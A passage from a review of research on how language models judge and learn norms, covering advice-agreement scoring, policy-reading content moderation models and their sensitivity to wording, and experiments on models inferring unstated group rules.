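stated agreement = *A* / (all suggestions from both sides)

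explicit agreement = *A* / (*A* + *C*)

Suppose the panel advises the woman to say that the secrecy hurts and to ask to meet Pia, and advises against checking Finn's phone or forbidding the walks. A model recommends talking about the secrecy, forbidding the walks and seeing a therapist, and advises against checking the phone. Three suggestions appear in both sets of advice, and the panel and the model agree about the secrecy and the phone but disagree about the walks. Stated agreement is 2/8 = 0.25, explicit agreement is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and the overall score is their average, 0.46.

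Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, had the highest overall score, at 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, almost the same as two other models, and a model from a Danish company came last with 0.484. These scores are better than they look, because even a perfect match would score only 0.75 overall. If both sides gave the same four suggestions, stated agreement would be only 4/8.

The formula also penalises long answers. If the model in the example added four harmless suggestions that the panel never mentioned, its stated agreement would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gave shorter and more general advice than the larger Mistral model, so it may have scored well partly because its answers were short.

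This test is more natural than a rating scale because the dilemmas are real and the models answer in free text. But the panel consists of public figures who are also there to entertain, and they may avoid unpopular opinions on air. The score also depends on many steps carried out by language models, one of which was itself being tested. Kostiuk and colleagues had people check individual steps, but not whether the final scores match human judgements of agreement. Three other Danes would probably also give different advice, so giving the same dilemmas to a second panel would provide a useful baseline.

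## Tests of models that are given a written rule or must infer a group's norm

A model can predict Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour very well and still judge behaviour poorly for a particular forum or police department, whose rules may be stricter or looser than most people's. A group with written rules can give them to the model along with each comment. Otherwise, the model has to infer the rules from how members behave.

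### One comment under two policies

Suppose a forum member posts a photo of their badly parked car, and another member replies, "Nice parking, genius." A forum for learner drivers has the policy "Remove comments that mock another member, even as a joke." A forum for old friends has the policy "Remove comments only if they threaten someone or insult a group of people. Teasing is fine." The reply breaks the first policy but not the second.

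An ordinary toxicity classifier gives the reply the same score on both forums. A policy-reading classifier can return "remove" for one forum and "keep" for the other, and its verdicts correspond to normative labels. If the learners later decide to allow friendly teasing, a moderator can edit one sentence of the policy without anyone having to label new examples or retrain the model.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for models that judge images, pairs two judgements of the same image under policies that require different verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Under this scoring, a model that ignored the policy and always removed "Nice parking, genius" would score zero, even though it would be right on one of the two forums, for an accuracy of 50%.

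### Models that read a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models with public weights. They take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for risks that are too nuanced for small classifiers, for developers who have too few labelled examples, and for uses where a good, explained label matters more than speed. The test results come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

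| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without training on policies | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

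For the first column, each model received several policies together, and an answer counted as correct only if the label was right under all of them. This measure is harsh because, if errors are independent, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training the larger model to read policies raised this score by 14 points, but raised F1 by less than three points on the two older data sets.

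OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The models are also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. The models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that differs from the policy they were given. A moderator who relies on this reasoning should therefore check it against the actual policy.

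*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a written policy to posts from Bluesky, a social network. Two of the researchers labelled each of 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged 27 unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, found about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 others, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms, but it scored only 0.22 because it found just 12% of the unsafe posts.

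The researchers also varied how much of the policy each model received. With only the labels' names and short definitions, models flagged far too many posts. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But those rules came from the company whose software assigns labels such as "nudity". Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for labels such as "rude" and "intolerance", so the improvement may not carry over to judgements of respect. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, often disagreed about the "rude" label. Gemma 4 would cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 would cite an exception and call the post safe.

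A group can also convey its standard through past decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 well-chosen examples of earlier rulings in place of the rules, its F1 was almost the same (0.59), but the examples roughly tripled the cost and time. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that finds stored precedents resembling a new post and takes a vote of their labels. To allow friendly teasing, moderators would relabel the stored examples of teasing, without retraining the model or rewriting a prompt.

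### The same rule in different words

Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Spotify researchers, tested this with 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation, using either the original policy or one of five rewrites with nearly the same meaning. Accuracy was highest with a version that used sections and bullet points and lowest with a wordier version.

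Two of the rewrites, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different verdicts on some requests. Two prompts that are each wrong on about 21% of requests could disagree on as many as 42%, if they are never wrong on the same ones. Developers who compare only overall accuracy would miss these disagreements, which determine whose requests the system blocks.

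Adding new facts and examples to the policy improved average accuracy, though more for some categories than others. The wordier version added no information, so developers shouldn't conclude from it that short policies work best.

Models newer than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, are also sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewrites certified as equivalent caused excess changes of verdict when four models judged records of AI agents' actions. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A developer therefore has to test a model's robustness with the specific policy the model will apply.

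### Whether the policy determines the verdict

Stable verdicts don't show that a model is applying the policy either, since a model that ignored it would also be stable. *LPG* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rule that each text broke, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, then gave the right answer 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, did so only 36% of the time. In most of the other cases, it evidently still found a violation, although no remaining rule banned the text. Qwen's 64% may overstate how well it applied the policy. Without reasoning, it was poor at finding violations even with the full policy (an F1 of 26.9%), so some of its correct answers may reflect a tendency to answer "safe" regardless of the policy.

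Majumdar's team found something similar with Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content. It scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. Such specialised models have learned one definition of unsafe content and seem to apply it whatever the prompt contains.

The remedy in *SingGuard* (2026) is to train a model on the same content under different policies. The developers widen or narrow a rule, or add an exemption, then relabel the content to match. In the motoring example, the model would see "Nice parking, genius" labelled "remove" under the learners' policy and "keep" once the policy exempted teasing. It couldn't get both right by memorising that the sentence is rude.

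Models still struggle to apply long policies with exceptions. On *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply policies they have just read, GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the main measure, at only 54.2%. Exceptions and conditions lowered scores considerably. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when it received the whole policy, but 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 gained only about one point from judging rules separately. Liao and colleagues had found that models' verdicts on OpenAI's 57 rules changed when the models judged all the rules together. The *SafePyramid* results suggest that separate verdicts are more accurate, at least for smaller models.

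### Enforcement without moderators

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even without these technical faults, a prompt couldn't replace the way communities govern themselves. Volunteer moderators debate hard cases, members appeal against decisions, and the community's understanding of a rule changes in the process. If a model takes over enforcement, volunteers lose the practice through which they learned how their rules work. They may also start to phrase rules so that the model can apply them. The Spotify researchers share this last worry. Structured wording scored best in their test, which gives staff a reason to prefer tidy rules over rules that suit complicated cases.

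Neither paper measures whether communities lose expertise in this way, though it is plausible. Part of the argument also applies to ordinary classifiers, whose standard is even harder for members to read or change. Neumann and colleagues add that models learn from past language, while communities keep changing how they use words. Editing the policy only partly solves this, because the learners' forum can rewrite its rule today but the model will still interpret "mock" according to older text. They advise using models to assist human moderators and letting members contest decisions. That advice holds even for a very accurate model, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal.

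### Rules that nobody has written down

Communities also enforce rules that appear in no policy. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied such rules on Reddit by looking for patterns in the comments that its different communities had removed. *Reading the Room* cites this work as evidence that online groups often enforce local norms by removing or ignoring a comment without explaining why.

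One removed comment doesn't identify the rule it broke, but many removed comments together give more evidence. Suppose half of all comments contain a link, and links are allowed. The chance that five removed comments all contain one is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A researcher with thousands of removed comments can therefore find rules that a newcomer could only guess at from one.

### A newcomer and 48 arbitrary norms

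*Reading the Room* tests whether a language model that joins a group can learn the group's unstated rule. The group is two copies of GPT-5-nano that know the rule, and the newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small open model. The three models debate 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds for each question. If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the others share their answers and reasoning, which makes the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more often as the questions go on.

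The researchers chose 48 rules with no purpose. Ten of them use invented words, and the other 38 concern symbols, ordinary words, set phrases or the length of a message. Some kinds were much easier to learn than others:

| Kind of norm | Example | Average rate of following |
|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Minimum count | Use "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Property of the whole message | Write exactly three paragraphs | 32% |
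| Substitution | Write "drendal" in place of "and" | 30% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

These rates come from newcomers with extra help. A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, barely improved these results.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

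- **Direct Edit** changes the draft to match the established members' messages, without formulating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the rule and then edits the draft to fit it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages from established members with newcomer messages that met with refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member teaches or enforces it.

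Direct Edit worked best, with an average of 61%. The model that ran the module mattered even more. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 but only 12% and 6% with the other two. Success could also depend on details as trivial as the choice of word. With Qwen running Direct Edit, the newcomer learned to open its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

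The researchers conclude that models need a dedicated mechanism for learning norms, but the newcomer with only a memory may have failed partly because it wasn't told to look for a norm. Its prompt told it to be helpful and to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but not that a rule might exist. The modules' prompts told the model to look for a rule or to match the other members. The Contrastive module was also at a disadvantage, because its editing prompt required plain text without special characters, although a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

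### Copying habits along with the norm

In a further experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module's description of the norm correctly included the lightning bolt but also required the other three. In general, the better a newcomer followed the real norm, the more it copied the irrelevant habits. The two modules that take refusals into account, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied them somewhat less.

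Many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but this comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers counted a message as copying if it contained any of the habits. If a newcomer copies each of three habits in 30% of its messages, independently of the others, 66% of its messages contain at least one.

Copying everything is also a sensible strategy when it has no drawback, since it gets the newcomer into the debate. The researchers therefore added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that understood the norm would skip the sonnet. In earlier research that they cite, preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback. The models did much worse after these changes, and with Gemma 4 running the module, both accuracy and norm-following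 fell by more than half.

The researchers take this as proof of indiscriminate imitation. The sonnets could also have distracted the models by making a small symbol hard to notice among so much text. Repeating the test with the same habits but no word limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

A newcomer that had gained access with all four features could have found the norm by dropping one feature per message. If the others stopped responding, the missing feature would be the norm, and three such messages would always be enough. None of the four modules plans such experiments. The researchers suggest that future systems should work out whether the community would have objected if a particular behaviour had been absent.

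### What arbitrary norms gain and lose

Pointless rules make it possible to separate learning from recall. A model may thank its host because it has read thousands of texts about thanking hosts, but it could not have learned to write "drendal" for "and" from its training texts. The researchers add that real societies also have arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, and enforce them vigorously.

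The separation isn't complete. Writing messages of at least three paragraphs was one of the norms that models followed most often, but many language models write that way anyway, so a score for that norm partly measures the model's usual style.

The experiment's bigger weakness is that it is unrealistic. No simple program can test for courtesy the way it can test for a check mark. In the experiment, every violation meets with refusal, nothing else does, and all members agree on the rule. Real communities overlook some violations, punish some innocent remarks and argue about what the rule is. Real norms also often have a purpose, which helps people apply them to new cases. A rookie officer who understands that drivers find it frightening to be stopped can work out why an explanation matters and when it can wait. That kind of understanding doesn't help with "zorbax". The experiment is therefore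 good evidence that these models confuse norms with habits when they have only surface patterns to go on, but weaker evidence about norms of respect.

### A hidden norm in a group chat

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses norms that people might have in real life. In one kind of group, friends respond to bad news with a practical question, and sympathy would seem out of place. Other groups deflect praise, answer yes-or-no questions with a single word or never apologise for obvious mistakes.

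A model receives the transcript of a group chat, usually about 27 messages long, in which members follow the hidden norm two or three times. It must then answer a final message to which the norm applies. The researchers first gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview the final message without the demonstrations and discarded the scenario if its reply already followed the norm. This removes norms that match a model's usual style, but it also leaves 38 scenarios that a typical AI assistant gets wrong, which partly explains the low scores with an ordinary prompt.

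Eight models answered under four prompts: a simple request for the next message, an instruction to reply only to the latest message, a request to take account of the group's tone and habits, and a note that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm. Each model answered three times, and a scenario counted as a success if at least two answers followed the norm.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions a possible norm |
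|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The other two prompts made no difference on average. Mentioning a possible norm raised the average from 33% to 46%, mostly because of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The gains for those two models are far too large to dismiss as a difference of one scenario, but GPT-5.5's change of 2.6 points is just one scenario out of 38.

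Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, including its own. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. The judge was too strict overall, accepting 29 answers while the human checker accepted 38. The main pattern remained when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers instead, so favouritism towards its own answers probably doesn't explain Gemini's result.

When an additional prompt told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the response, their scores were close to perfect. The models could evidently copy the pattern, but without the prompt most didn't use the conversation as a guide to how to answer. This supports the suspicion that the newcomers with only a memory in *Reading the Room* failed partly because nothing had prompted them to look for a rule.

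### Norms as sanctions and norms as patterns

Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Reading the Room*, understands norms through their enforcement. In that paper's account, a community classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and its members punish or exclude those who behave unacceptably. Almost any rule, even a silly one, can survive if enough people enforce it. To learn a norm, a newcomer therefore has to notice which behaviour the group punishes, not just which is common.

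*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person deciding what to do as something like a language model that continues a pattern. The person works out what kind of situation this is and what kind of person they are, then does what someone like them does in a situation like this. If a rookie officer remembers ten stops that began with a greeting, the officer will probably begin the next one with a greeting. The more of those memories we replaced with stops that began with an order, the more likely the officer would be to begin with an order.

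The two accounts overlap, because Leibo and colleagues also define normative behaviour by a shared pattern of approval and disapproval. They disagree with many earlier theories, including, by their count, some of Hadfield's work, about how disapproval affects behaviour. In a theory where people weigh benefits against burdens, the rookie greets drivers to avoid a reprimand. If a reprimand has probability *q* and burden *L*, and greeting has burden *k*, the rookie greets drivers when *qL* > *k*. Leibo and colleagues treat the reprimand as information that becomes part of the context and makes a curt opening a less likely continuation, both for the rookie and for co-workers who hear about it.

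The copied habits show why Hadfield's distinction matters. A system that continues patterns treats the lightning bolt and the star alike, as things members do, and only the refusals show which is a norm and which is a habit. The modules that used refusals copied the habits less, as her account would predict, but Direct Edit, which ignores refusals, followed the norms best. Following a norm therefore doesn't prove that a model has identified it as one, much as Bicchieri warned that behaviour alone can't reveal a social norm.

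LoSoNA fits the pattern account better. It provides demonstrations but doesn't test how a model responds to sanctions, and two or three demonstrations were enough for the best models once the prompt mentioned a norm. The effect of that prompt also fits the idea that behaviour depends on which question a person or model is answering. But LoSoNA's "norms" may not qualify under either definition, because Hadfield's requires enforcement, and Leibo and colleagues' requires a convention that holds among strangers across a society, not just in one group of friends.

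Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms. The newcomers with only a memory mostly didn't, which counts against the conjecture for those models. However, their instructions may have cast them more as helpful assistants than as members of a group.

The results under the word limit are harder to interpret. Children who drop costly, pointless actions behave as a theory of costs and benefits predicts, while the models apparently kept copying. But Leibo and colleagues maintain that pattern completion can reproduce every effect of incentives. For example, a child may have learned that people in a hurry skip unnecessary steps. If pattern completion can explain both results, this experiment can't be evidence against it.

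Their theory has a clearer implication for written rules. It distinguishes explicit norms, which a person recalls and applies, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the brain's equivalent of a model's weights. When the two conflict, they expect the person to follow the implicit norm. Llama Guard and DynaGuard behaved this way when they followed their training instead of the policy in the prompt. But gpt-oss-safeguard improved when OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy it received, so training can also build in a habit of following the written rule.

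These experiments tested models, but both accounts are mainly about people. Researchers could put people and models into the same debates and separately vary how many members share a habit and whether anyone objects when someone doesn't follow it. If newcomers kept copying a universal habit after seeing that nobody minded its absence, precedent would explain their behaviour better than sanctions would. If they dropped that habit but kept following a norm that the group enforced, they would be responding to the sanctions.
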